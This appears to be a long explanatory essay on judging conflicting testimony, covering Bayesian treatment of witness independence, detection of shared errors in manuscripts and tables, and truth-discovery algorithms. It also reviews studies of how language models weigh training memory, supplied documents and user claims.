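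Most people would not believe in a resurrection on the word of 37 such witnesses, and they would be right, because real witnesses are hardly ever that independent. Earman says he would not believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people reported them, because media stories shape what people report. He also doubts that witnesses caught up in collective hysteria, as at a faith healing, meet even his weak condition.

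The philosopher Arif Ahmed argued in 2015 that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the independence that Babbage's argument needs. Even a small chance of a shared error limits how much their agreement should count. Suppose there was a 5% chance that a rumor aboard the rescue ship would have led every witness to report a break in an intact ship. P(E | not-H) then can't fall below 5%, however many witnesses there are, so their combined ratio can't exceed 20. If the probability of a break starts at 10%, their testimony can't raise it above 69%.

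According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ahmed concedes that partly dependent witnesses can still overcome a low prior if the likelihood ratio for each further witness does not approach 1 too quickly. So testimony can in principle establish something very improbable, but whether it has done so depends on the case. Tucker complains in *Miracles, historical testimonies, and probabilities* that Hume, his critics and his defenders all debated testimony without the critical methods that German biblical scholars began developing in the late eighteenth century. When a model checks an improbable story, finding out whether the witnesses shared a source will often be more useful than finding another witness.

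### Why agreement on a detail is strong evidence

Hume also thought that testimony loses force as the event it reports becomes more unusual. Richard Price, who published Bayes's work, objected that we believe a newspaper's report of a winning lottery number despite the enormous odds against that number. Earman shows that each was right about a different kind of report.

If a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that ticket 79 won a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the probability that it did is 90%. If the same witness reports that a white ball was drawn from an urn containing one white ball and 999 black ones, the probability that it was is only 1 in 112. In the lottery, a mistaken witness could have named any of 999 wrong tickets, so they would rarely name 79 by accident. In the urn case, a witness who is mistaken about a black ball always reports "white." If the witness had bet on ticket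 79 and named it whenever they gave a false report, the probability that it won would also be 1 in 112.

Whether the Titanic broke apart has only two possible answers, so any witnesses who are wrong will give the same wrong answer. Agreement on a name, date or odd detail is stronger evidence if errors would be spread over many alternatives, but they often aren't. The townspeople of Terni who misdated Luigi Trastulli's death mostly chose the same wrong month, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it would have been if errors were spread randomly across months.

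Two witnesses who independently give the same unusual detail can therefore be convincing even if neither is reliable. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of asking someone for a seven-digit code they say they can't remember. They blurt out a number, and a second, independent source then blurts out the same one. The chance of a random match is one in ten million. Tucker concludes that unreliable sources can together generate knowledge, once the analyst has ruled out other explanations, such as both sources repeating a familiar taxi company's phone number. He calls this "generation", as opposed to "transmission" by a single source, a distinction he also uses in his later book *Historiographic Reasoning* (2025).

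Tucker says the sources' reliabilities matter little in such a case, but they can't be zero. Suppose each source has a 1% chance of recalling the code and otherwise picks a number at random. If they agree, the odds that their code is right are about 1,000 to 1. With a 0.1% chance of recall, the odds are about 10 to 1. If neither source has any memory of the code, the match is a very unlikely coincidence and gives no evidence of what the code is.

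In a 2003 model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, agreement between sources also changes how much we should trust them. A source in their model is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. The Titanic rates fit this model if each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable and unreliable witnesses say "it broke" 40% of the time.

| Independent reports of a break | Probability that it broke | Probability that a given witness is reliable |
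|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| One | 28% | 20% |
| Two | 58% | 41% |
| Three | 83% | 59% |

When one person reports something improbable, we trust that person less. If others independently report the same thing, our trust in the first person recovers and then rises above its original level.

Claveau points out in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that treating unreliable sources as random is a limitation of the model. Officers protecting the same employer would all lean the same way rather than answer at random, so their agreement would be poor evidence that they were honest. Tucker goes further and calls it a logical fallacy to raise the estimate of a source's reliability because other sources agree with it. His example is disinformation campaigns, which plant many matching stories so that they seem to confirm one another. This is a good reason to check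 for a common origin first. But if the sources are independent, the last column of the table follows from Bayes' rule just as the middle one does, so "fallacy" seems too strong.

Accounts can also support one another without saying the same thing. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) gives an example with three witnesses of doubtful reliability. One says that John was at the crime scene, another that he has a gun, and the third that he deposited a large sum shortly after the robbery. None of them says that John committed the robbery, but together their accounts make a strong case that he did.

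### Can historians supply the numbers?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how often a frightened passenger in a lifeboat would report a break that didn't happen. Vanderburgh's *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (2005) defends Hume against Earman and opens with Aristotle's advice to seek only as much precision as the subject allows. In a later book, Vanderburgh argues that numerical probabilities apply only in a narrow set of cases, such as games of chance.

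Even Tucker, who thinks that Bayes' rule best explains how historians reason, agrees that they don't calculate with it. Reviewing his 2004 book, a critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes him to mean that the reasoning is tacit, and that a difference of an order of magnitude between two explanations can be enough without exact figures. Tucker also warns against simply counting how often a source has been right. A spy could build trust with a long run of true but trivial reports before telling one important lie.

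A better reply to the objection is to use ranges instead of defending 70% and 20%. We can choose one set of figures that a skeptic would accept and another that an enthusiast would accept, and see which conclusions hold for both.

| Independent reports of a break | Skeptic: prior 5%, rates 40% and 20% | Original example: prior 10%, rates 70% and 20% | Enthusiast: prior 30%, rates 75% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
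| One | 10% | 28% | 68% |
| Three | 30% | 83% | 98% |
| Five | 63% | 98% | over 99% |
| Ten | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

With three witnesses, the answer depends on whose figures we use, so a model should not present 83% as a finding. With five, even the skeptic should conclude that the ship probably broke.

The real testimony included four denials. If we set them against the survivors who described the after part righting itself, counting each of their eight boats as one account, the probability of a break is still 81% on the skeptic's figures, which give each denial a ratio of 60% ÷ 80%, or 0.75. The skeptic can reasonably reply that the survivors spent days together on the Carpathia, so their accounts may not be independent. Using wider ranges for the rates doesn't address that objection.

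A model should not report an answer as precise as "82.7%" when its inputs are guesses. But historians who decline to use numbers still have to decide whether three witnesses outweigh one official. Writing down the assumptions at least lets a reader see which of them the answer depends on.

### Do models' confidence levels follow the rule?

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether language models change their confidence as Bayes' rule requires. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and arithmetic, with no evidence or with one of several kinds of supporting text, and recorded each model's answer and confidence. These are GPT-4o's results on the science questions when it stated its confidence in words.

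| Text supplied | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 73% |
| Good evidence | 99% | 92% |
| Good evidence with some sentences left out | 95% | 82% |
| Good evidence plus false sentences | 98% | 91% |
| False sentences only | 88% | 68% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 90% | 88% |
| Evidence for a different question | 86% | 70% |

Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant text lowered confidence when it should have left it unchanged, although text from an entirely different subject lowered it less. False evidence had inconsistent effects. On the arithmetic problems, it raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74% to 93%, while the share of correct answers fell from 8% to 2%.

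Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of evidence that contained the right answer, for example by crediting it to a reputable authority or to an anonymous post. The models generally stated more confidence when the evidence was stronger, but they sometimes gave fewer correct answers when it came from a more credible source or had more detail.

The study tests Bayes' rule only indirectly, because it measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. A model that switches from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts" after reading a false passage may be very confident in the new answer and much less confident in the old one, which could be a sensible response to the passage. To test the rule directly, researchers would have to ask how probable the same claim is before and after each piece of evidence, and check the size of the change. A model that went from 10% to 90% after one typical witness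 supported the claim would have moved in the right direction, but it should have risen only to 28%.

Both models are also old as of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models behave. None of the questions involved several witnesses, so the study doesn't show whether a model would treat three people repeating one story as three separate reports.

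## Finding accounts that share an origin

Three people who repeat one witness add no evidence to that witness's report, but they seldom say they are repeating it, so readers have to work that out from the accounts. Scholars who edit ancient texts have been doing this for more than two hundred years. The author's manuscript has usually been lost, and the surviving copies of copies disagree, so editors group them by their mistakes. Two copies that share an odd mistake probably descend from an earlier copy that had it. Shared correct readings don't show this, because both copyists may just have copied accurately.

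### What shared mistakes reveal

In Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), Paolo Chiesa compares the three main manuscripts of a satire that Seneca wrote about the Roman emperor Claudius. Two of them have the meaningless "actibus" where the third has "ac talibus" ("and such"). Chiesa concludes that those two come from a lost copy that already had the mistake, so together they count only as much as the third manuscript. All three also have a word for "fame" where Seneca named a lowbrow kind of stage show, so they share a more distant ancestor, and an editor can't trust a reading just because all three have it.

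According to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, a good clue is a mistake that is hard to make independently and hard for a later copyist to correct. The same two manuscripts both replace the rare word "mimum" with the common "nimium," but two copyists could each have made that slip, so it would not link the manuscripts by itself. The "Wilhelm" that a prankster added to a German minister's first names is a good clue because no two journalists would have invented it separately.

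Charles Babbage, who argued that independent witnesses could establish a miracle, applied the same reasoning to tables of logarithms. Around 1721, printers in Beijing produced Chinese tables to ten decimal places. Correct logarithms are the same in every table, so even tens of thousands of matching correct entries don't show where a table came from. In 1827 Babbage checked the Chinese tables for six errors from the tables that Adriaan Vlacq had published in the Netherlands in 1628, and found all six, as Roegel (2012) recounts in *Vlacq's tables in Chinese*. In both tables, the logarithm of 57,628 has an 8 where it should have a 4, and the next logarithm has a 4 where it should have an 8. Two people calculating separately would hardly ever both make that swap. Roegel cautions that an earlier book had already named Vlacq as the source, so Babbage may have known the answer before he looked.

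A shared mistake shows that copies have a common origin, but it may not show which one. In the 1480s or earlier, the Florentine scholar Politian noticed that some leaves in a manuscript of Cicero's letters were out of order, so that part of Book 8 interrupted Book 9. Every other copy he knew had the same jumbled text, though its leaves were in order, and he concluded that they all came from that manuscript. Scholars have often repeated his conclusion, but Reeve (2025), in *The Disorder in P and M of Cicero's Letters Ad familiares*, points out that the manuscript was itself copied in 1392 from a ninth-century one whose leaves had once been in the same wrong order. A scribe could have picked up the disorder from either, and Reeve finds evidence that copies from northern Italy descend from a different copy of the older manuscript.

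Editors have the most trouble with a copyist who used two manuscripts at once and took the better reading each time. Chiesa warns that the result may have no obvious mistakes and look like the best copy of all, although it adds nothing to the two it came from. A modern writer produces the same kind of text by comparing two websites, fixing whatever looks wrong and citing neither.

### Putting a number on copying

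Computer scientists ran into this problem when they began combining facts from many websites. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of false information that had spread across several sources. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned the editors' rule into a calculation.

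Suppose each source gets an item wrong with probability ε, and there are *n* equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability ε² ÷ *n*. If one source copies a share *c* of its entries from the other, the probability rises to *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε² ÷ *n*, because every copied mistake is a match. With ε = 20%, *c* = 80% and *n* = 100, the settings that Dong and colleagues used for online bookstores, the probability is 0.04% for independent sources and about 16% with copying.

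| On one item, the two sources | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the true answer | 64% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Agree on a false answer | 0.04% | 16% | 400 |
| Disagree | 36% | 7% | 0.2 |

The ratios multiply, as they do for witnesses. If we start from a 20% chance that one bookstore copies another, and both list the same correct authors for ten books, the chance rises to 61%. If one of those ten shared answers is false, it rises to 99.8%. If they agree correctly on eight books and disagree on two, it falls to 4%.

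The figure of 400 depends on errors being spread over 100 wrong answers. If there is only one wrong answer, as with whether the Titanic broke in two, the ratio drops to 4.2. A popular mistake also lowers the ratio, because people can make it independently. One extension of the method therefore treats a common false value as weaker evidence of copying than a rare one.

The basic calculation doesn't show which source copied from the other. Dong and colleagues infer this from accuracy. If the entries that two sources share are much more or less accurate than the rest of one source's entries, that source is probably the copier. Historians can often use a simpler clue, the documents' dates, because an earlier document can't have copied from a later one.

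A suspected copy can keep part of its vote, because copiers may check or add some things themselves. If *p* is the chance of copying and *c* is the share of a copier's claims that are copied, the second source gets 1 − *cp* of a vote. Suppose three sources agree, *p* is 40% for each pair and *c* is 80%. The first source gets 1 vote, the second 0.68 and the third 0.68², or 0.46, for a total of about 2.1 votes instead of 3.

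### Estimating truth and reliability together

To use the table above, we need to know which shared answers are false, which is usually what we are trying to find out. Truth discovery is a family of algorithms that get around this by estimating two things in turn: how probable each claim is, given the reliability of its sources, and how reliable each source is, given the probability of its claims. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published an early version in 1979 for medical records in which clinicians had noted different answers about the same patient. TruthFinder, from 2007, applied the idea to websites. As Dong and colleagues describe it, TruthFinder rates a claim by the chance that at least one source making it is right, and ignores the sources that disagree. Their own method counts both sides. Without the check for copying, it goes like this:

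1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, *A*.
2. Give each source a weight of *nA* ÷ (1 − *A*). This is a likelihood ratio: the chance of the source giving the right answer, *A*, divided by the chance of it giving one particular wrong answer, (1 − *A*) ÷ *n*.
3. For each possible answer, multiply the weights of the sources that give it. An answer that no source gives gets 1. Divide each result by the total for all possible answers to get its probability.
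4. Set each source's new accuracy to the average probability of its claims.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers settle.

Here is an invented example, in which four sources date three events in a small town.

| Source | Flood | Strike | Mill fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | 1902 | 1911 | 1920 |
| Newspaper | 1902 | 1911 | 1921 |
| Memoir | 1902 | 1912 | 1923 |
| Website | 1902 | 1912 | 1923 |

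With a starting accuracy of 80% and ten possible wrong dates for each event, every source has a weight of 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 40. For the fire, 1923 gets 40 × 40 = 1,600, the dates 1920 and 1921 get 40 each, and the other eight possible dates get 1 each. The total is 1,688, so 1923 has a probability of 95%. The strike's two dates tie at just under 50% each, and the flood's date is practically certain.

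The memoir's new accuracy is the average of its three claims, (100% + 50% + 95%) ÷ 3, or 82%. The diary's is (100% + 50% + 2%) ÷ 3, or 51%. In the second round, the memoir and the website therefore have weights of about 44 each, and the diary and the newspaper about 10 each. This breaks the tie over the strike and raises 1912 to 94%.

But if the website's author took all three dates from the memoir, the website should not count as a separate source, and the same calculation gives a very different result.

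| | Website treated as independent | Website treated as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Diary's accuracy after one round | 51% | 76% |
| Memoir's accuracy after one round | 82% | 45% |
| Strike in 1911, second round | 5% | 98% |
| Strike in 1912, second round | 94% | Under 1% |
| Fire in 1920, second round | Under 1% | 40% |
| Fire in 1921, second round | Under 1% | 40% |
| Fire in 1923, second round | 99% | 10% |

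The undetected copy added a vote on the date of the fire and also made the memoir look reliable. That apparent reliability then determined the answer about the strike as well. With the copy removed, either the diary's or the newspaper's date for the fire could be right, and these sources can't settle which.

Looking for copiers at this point would flag the wrong pair. If we accept 1912 and 1923 as true, the memoir and the website share only true dates, and the chance that one copied the other is 30%. The diary and the newspaper now appear to share a false date for the strike, so the chance for that pair is 71%. Dong and colleagues therefore check for copying from the first round, allowing for each shared value to be true or false.

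Their experiments show the same danger. In simulated data where four out of five sources were copiers, methods that learned each source's accuracy without detecting copying did worse than a simple vote. The researchers also used listings from 877 online bookstores to identify who wrote various computer science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote got 71 right. Learning accuracy raised this to 79, detecting copying raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. When only the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most were allowed to vote, the result was 58, so being widely copied did not indicate accuracy.

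Deliberate liars can still get past the check. In another simulation, 1,000 sources that copied everything from one liar could not overturn a single true value against 25 ordinary sources. But six were enough if they copied only half of their other entries and filled in the rest at random, which made them look independent. Four were enough if the liar was right about everything else.

In 2015, Dong and other researchers at Google proposed Knowledge-Based Trust, which would judge a web page by how many of its facts were right instead of by how many other pages linked to it. Software first had to extract simple facts from each page, and the method tried to distinguish the software's mistakes from the page's own errors. Language models can now do much of that extraction.

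### Language models and conflicting tables

Database researchers call merging conflicting entries "data fusion". In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the values that different sources reported for a book, a film or a flight, and asked it which were correct. They compared its answers with those of four older methods, including majority voting. Their main measure was the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned values that are right) and recall (the share of right values that the method returns).

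| Task | Sources | Best older method, F1 | GPT-4o-mini, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of books | 894 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Directors of films | 15 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Flight times and gates | 38 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The model's figures come from the best of sixteen prompts for each task, so they slightly overstate its performance. The choice of prompt mattered. On the books, prompts that used general words such as "entity" and "source" scored at most 0.53, while those that mentioned authors and sellers scored as high as 0.78.

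To test whether the model already knew some of the answers from training, Kucuk and colleagues replaced the real flight codes with meaningless ones. The best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905, so the model was working mostly from the values it was given, at least for flights.

The model could have done this without judging the sources. Each prompt covered only one book, film or flight, so it didn't show how accurate a seller had been on other books or which other sellers shared its mistakes. Part of the model's advantage probably came from recognizing the same answer in different formats. Some sources wrote a departure time as "08:00 AM" and others added a date and a time zone, and the older methods could treat these as conflicting answers. The comparison also left out Dong and colleagues' method. A model that does well on this test might still count the memoir and the website in the small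 town as two independent sources.

Results varied erratically between models. A Claude Sonnet model did best on the books, with 0.80, but scored 0.34 on the flights because it returned far too few values. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The division of labor is more likely to last. A language model can recognize that two differently worded accounts make the same claim, and an algorithm with access to the whole table can then look for copying.

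Another option is to ask several models and combine their answers. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* does this by extending Dawid and Skene's method, with models in place of the clinicians. But models that learned from many of the same web pages have probably learned some of the same errors, so their agreement needs the same check as the bookstores' agreement.

### Why history is harder than bookselling

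Copy detection needs sources that overlap a lot. Even among the bookstores, only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs listed ten or more of the same books. Most witnesses to a historical event make only a handful of checkable claims, and two witnesses may share just one or two. The memoir's 45% in the worked example rests on three dates, far too few to judge how reliable its author was. Historians make up for this by using evidence that a table of values leaves out, such as wording. One borrowed phrase in Einhard's life of Charlemagne can reveal a source that a comparison of dates would miss.

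A single score for each source also hides differences between topics. John Dean was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up and wrong about many of Nixon's words, and an average of the two would be a poor guide to either. Kucuk and colleagues tested an older method that gives each source a separate reliability score for each topic. This worsens the shortage of claims in history, because a witness who made ten checkable statements may have made only two about any one topic.

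The calculation also assumes that the errors a source makes without copying are unrelated to one another, and *Data Fusion* (2015) still makes this assumption. Errors in a chronology are often related. Someone who dates a strike a year too late may also date everything that followed it a year too late. Two people who independently made that first mistake would then share a series of false dates, and the algorithm would classify them as copiers.

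Losing the original makes little difference if enough copies survive. When Dong and colleagues removed some of the copied sources from their simulated data, the results hardly changed if at least 50 sources remained. A rumor is harder to trace. If talk aboard the Carpathia persuaded some Titanic survivors that the ship had broken in two, their testimony would agree on that yes-or-no question but could differ in everything else, so an algorithm would have almost no evidence of a shared origin.

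Historical sources sometimes allow a clean test of whether accounts share an origin. Histories of the Haymarket trial, for example, may have relied on an abstract prepared by the defense lawyers instead of the full transcript. A researcher could compare the two, list what the abstract garbles or omits, and see which histories repeat those faults. However many do, they would count as one source for what the prosecution presented. A history without those faults might be independent, or its author might have copied from another book and corrected the mistakes.

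## When training memory, a document and the user disagree

Suppose a ninety-year-old from Terni tells a chatbot, "I was there when the police killed Luigi Trastulli, in October 1953. I was seventeen." The user has also pasted in a newspaper report of Trastulli's death from March 1949. Training memory may contain both years, because people who write about Alessandro Portelli's interviews usually mention both the wrong date and the right one. The model therefore has three sources for the date, but until recently researchers mostly tested such sources two at a time.

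### Memory against a document

In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the answers in documents with wrong ones and found that models tended to stick with what they had learned in training. By 2024, models were following documents much more readily. That year Wu, Wu and Zou, in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one that contained either the right answer or an altered one. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century in 20-year steps. They also made names progressively less plausible, changing Bob Green to Rob Greene, then to the invented Bilgorn Grevalle, and then to Blob Lawnface.

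| Model | Memory right, document wrong: gave the document's answer | Memory right, document wrong: kept its own | Memory wrong, document right: gave the document's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 overrode their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time," though the paper's abstract attributes that rate to models in general. Claude Opus adopted about half as many wrong answers from documents as GPT-4o and just as many right ones, so a model can resist incorrect documents without ignoring correct ones.

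The further an altered value was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. This is a problem for history, where errors are usually small. The people of Terni were off by four years, while ClashEval shifted dates by at least 20. If the trend continues below 20 years, models would adopt a typical historical error more often than any of the wrong dates in the test.

Wu and colleagues also measured a model's confidence in its own answer, using the probability it gave that answer before reading anything. For every 10-point increase in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. They used this finding to build a correction that keeps the answer from memory if the model was relatively more confident without the document than with it. The correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, but also made the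 model ignore correct documents more often.

All six models are long out of date. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran a simpler test on 31 mostly newer models, with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models generally answered from memory more often, but rewording the question alone could change how often a model did so by as much as 95 percentage points. A figure for how often a model believes documents therefore depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

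Keeping to memory isn't always right, either. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained before the 2026 men's soccer World Cup final. It would have learned that Argentina were the champions, but it should accept a supplied report that Spain had beaten them.

### All three at once

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how models weigh what they learned in training against claims from users and documents. They gave 27 models 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday life and 1,319 multiple-choice math problems, each in 13 versions. One version had only the question. Four added a single claim, right or wrong, from either the user or a document, and eight had a claim from each, in either order. For example, one question asked what kind of place uses a revolving door as a security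 measure, and the right answer was a bank. The wrong claim, a department store, was introduced with "I assume" when it came from the user and "documents say" when it came from a document.

The researchers compared the sources with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each one multiplies the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, being able to answer unaided multiplied the odds by 70, a correct claim from a document by 10.5, and a correct claim from the user by 7.9. The ratio of the user's effect to the document's was therefore 0.75, and a ratio below 1 means that the document helped more. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, with an average of 0.9, so documents usually helped slightly more than users did. For one Llama model, users helped more, with a ratio of 1.55.

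Memory had the most influence in the GPT-4o family and much less in the Llama family. It also had less influence on tasks where a model was weak. Llama 3 8B solved only 32% of the math problems unaided, and on math its own answer had far less influence than a claim from either outside source.

That comparison covers only correct claims. When a model started with the right answer and a single wrong sentence contradicted it, the model kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average. Wrong documents misled models more than wrong users did. When the model was wrong and the sentence was right, it accepted the correction 78% to 90% of the time. Li and colleagues call such models "impressionable" because they accept good and bad claims alike.

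The gap between users and documents nearly closed when the claims were fuller sentences ending in phrases like "from what I recall" or "according to recent findings." The ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on the everyday questions and from 0.84 to 0.99 on the math. Neither phrase gave the model anything to check, and the "document" was one sentence with no author, date or title, so the experiment shows how models respond to a label but not whether they can tell a recollection from research or would recognize a good document.

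Post-training, which turns a program that continues text into a chat assistant, strengthened the preference for documents. It lowered the Llama family's average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 and Qwen3's from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may favor authoritative sources, but they did not test this.

The researchers also fine-tuned two small models on all 13 versions of the questions. When the supplied claims were wrong, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 11% to 52%. But it accepted only 65% of the corrections it needed, down from 92%, so part of the improvement came from rejecting supplied claims more often, whether they were right or wrong.

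None of the questions were about history. Nobody can witness the answer to a math problem, so the study doesn't show how models treat a user who saw the event in question.

### How the user words a claim

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how wording affects whether models accept false claims. They wrote 3,462 false claims in 19 styles each and gave them to models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. After each claim, they asked the model separately whether the true answer was right and whether the false one was. A model counted as persuaded only if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood. They left out facts the model did not know to begin with.

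| Style | Example | Compared with other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a child | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." | More persuasive |
| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | More persuasive |
| Authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." | More persuasive |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France." | More persuasive |
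| Certainty | "The capital of France is definitely London." | No clear difference |
| Hearsay | "I've heard that London is the capital of France." | No clear difference |
| Someone else's belief | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." | Less persuasive |
| Doubt | "The capital of France might be London." | Less persuasive |

Some of this is sensible, since a reference book should count for more than somebody's brother, and "might be" should count for less than a flat statement. But "Okay sweetie" has no bearing on whether a claim is true, so it should have a likelihood ratio of 1. The result for "suppose" is harder to interpret, because a model that answers "yes" may only be answering under that supposition.

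Du and colleagues say one of their four dimensions covers the difference between firsthand and indirect knowledge, but all three styles they tested under it are indirect, so they didn't test claims such as "I saw it myself." Capitals would also be a poor subject for testing firsthand claims, since nobody learns them by being present. A better test would use claims about a single event. A model should give "I was there" considerable weight on what the crowd was shouting, and much less on what year it was.

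### How firmly models hold a true answer

A model can answer a question correctly every time and still be easily misled. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that one Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context. For example, it always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until several other AI agents in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

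In the main tests on four models, the misleading context was either the opinions of other agents or a passage credited to a source, ranging from a friend to an academic paper. Some passages contained no false statements. If the right answer was Newton, for example, true facts about Leibniz could still lead a model to answer "Leibniz." Claims from more authoritative sources did more harm, while a single agent who gave the right answer helped a lot.

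The falls in these tests were much smaller than in the first one, generally 11% to 29% with a single piece of misleading context. How far accuracy fell depended partly on what else the model knew. Xu and colleagues asked it about related facts and gave each answer a score:

score = share of tries with the main fact right × geometric mean of the shares for the related facts

A model that always got the main fact right, but got four related facts right 100%, 80%, 50% and 40% of the time, would score (1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4)^¼, or 0.63. When other agents disagreed with it, the Qwen3 model lost 18% of its accuracy on the highest-scoring third or so of the facts and 29% on the lowest-scoring third. By this measure, a model should be less ready to change its answer about the date the Titanic sank, because it gets many related facts right, than its answer about an isolated fact concerning a steelworker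 in Terni.

Asking a model to reconsider its answer nearly always helped, and cut that 29% to 16%. Asking it to reason step by step sometimes made results worse. When the passages came from authoritative sources, step-by-step reasoning raised the loss on the Qwen3 model's highest-scoring facts from 15% to 34%.

### Why memory favors the most copied version

Training, as explained earlier, reduces an error of −log *p*. Suppose the training text describes an event in version A 90 times and in version B 10 times, in otherwise identical sentences. If the model gives A a probability of *p* and B a probability of 1 − *p*, the total error is

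−90 log *p* − 10 log(1 − *p*)

If 90 accounts say A and 10 say B, and the model gives A probability *p*, the training loss is lowest when 90 ÷ *p* = 10 ÷ (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 90%. The calculation doesn't change if one reporter wrote A and 89 others copied it, while ten people who had been there each wrote B. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer will then say A every time and never mention B.

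Studies have found the same tendency in real training text, which is less tidy. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models answer a factual question better when more training documents are relevant to it, and worse when researchers remove those documents. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) assumes something similar about how often a fact appears, and predicts that facts that change over time will leave several competing answers in memory.

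In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that when training texts conflict, models also favor formal writing and writing with fewer spelling errors. They attribute this to models favoring features that correlate with agreeing with most of the data. A survivor's misspelled letter could therefore be at a disadvantage both because there is only one copy and because it is written informally.

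The most copied version is often the right one, as it has been for the Titanic since 1985. Developers also remove many duplicate pages before training, but this does little when many writers have retold the same story in their own words.

Fouilhé and colleagues found some evidence that fame matters less in newer models. Seventeen of their 31 models answered from memory more often when the question was about a frequently mentioned country, but this effect disappeared in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and 32B. They suggest that models trained on far more text may learn even rare facts well. That would help with obscure facts, but not with facts that most writers get wrong.

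### Are chatbots drowning out primary voices?

In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, argues that chatbots flatten the historical record because they rely on the most popular sources. Sand calls this the "lowest common denominator problem" and illustrates it with the diary of Setsuko S., a 16-year-old evacuated to the Japanese countryside during the Second World War. In August 1944 she read about civilian suicides on Saipan and wrote that she wanted to be "no weaker than the Japanese women who made the ultimate sacrifice." Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online.

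Sand asked three chatbots what she had written about Saipan. Gemini Pro described her as a typist on the island who went from pride to "profound disillusionment," and attributed the opening line of a soldier's diary to hers. ChatGPT invented quotations. DeepSeek correctly replied that it knew of no verifiable sources on the diary.

The diary's contents weren't available to any of the models, so the test mainly shows that two of the three made things up. But what they made up supports Sand's argument. Gemini drew on the most familiar story about Saipan and described a patriotic schoolgirl as a disillusioned witness. Sand also suspects that invention is fundamental to how chatbots work. DeepSeek didn't invent an answer, which is some evidence against that, but the test was only one question and Sand hesitates to generalize from it.

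Larger studies support the general complaint. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared the claims that 27 models made about 155 topics with web search results. Even the most varied model, GPT-5, gave at least 18.7% less varied information than Google, according to the University of Copenhagen's summary of the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) also found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. But newer models generally give more varied information, and variety isn't the same as attention to primary sources. A web search may be more varied partly because it turns up more mistakes.

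In *The Presence of Absence*, the historian Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about a Nazi children's book. It correctly identified a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, but in a later session it answered that Goebbels had never mentioned it. AI tools also led Waddington to Japanese foreign ministry records that she hadn't known existed.

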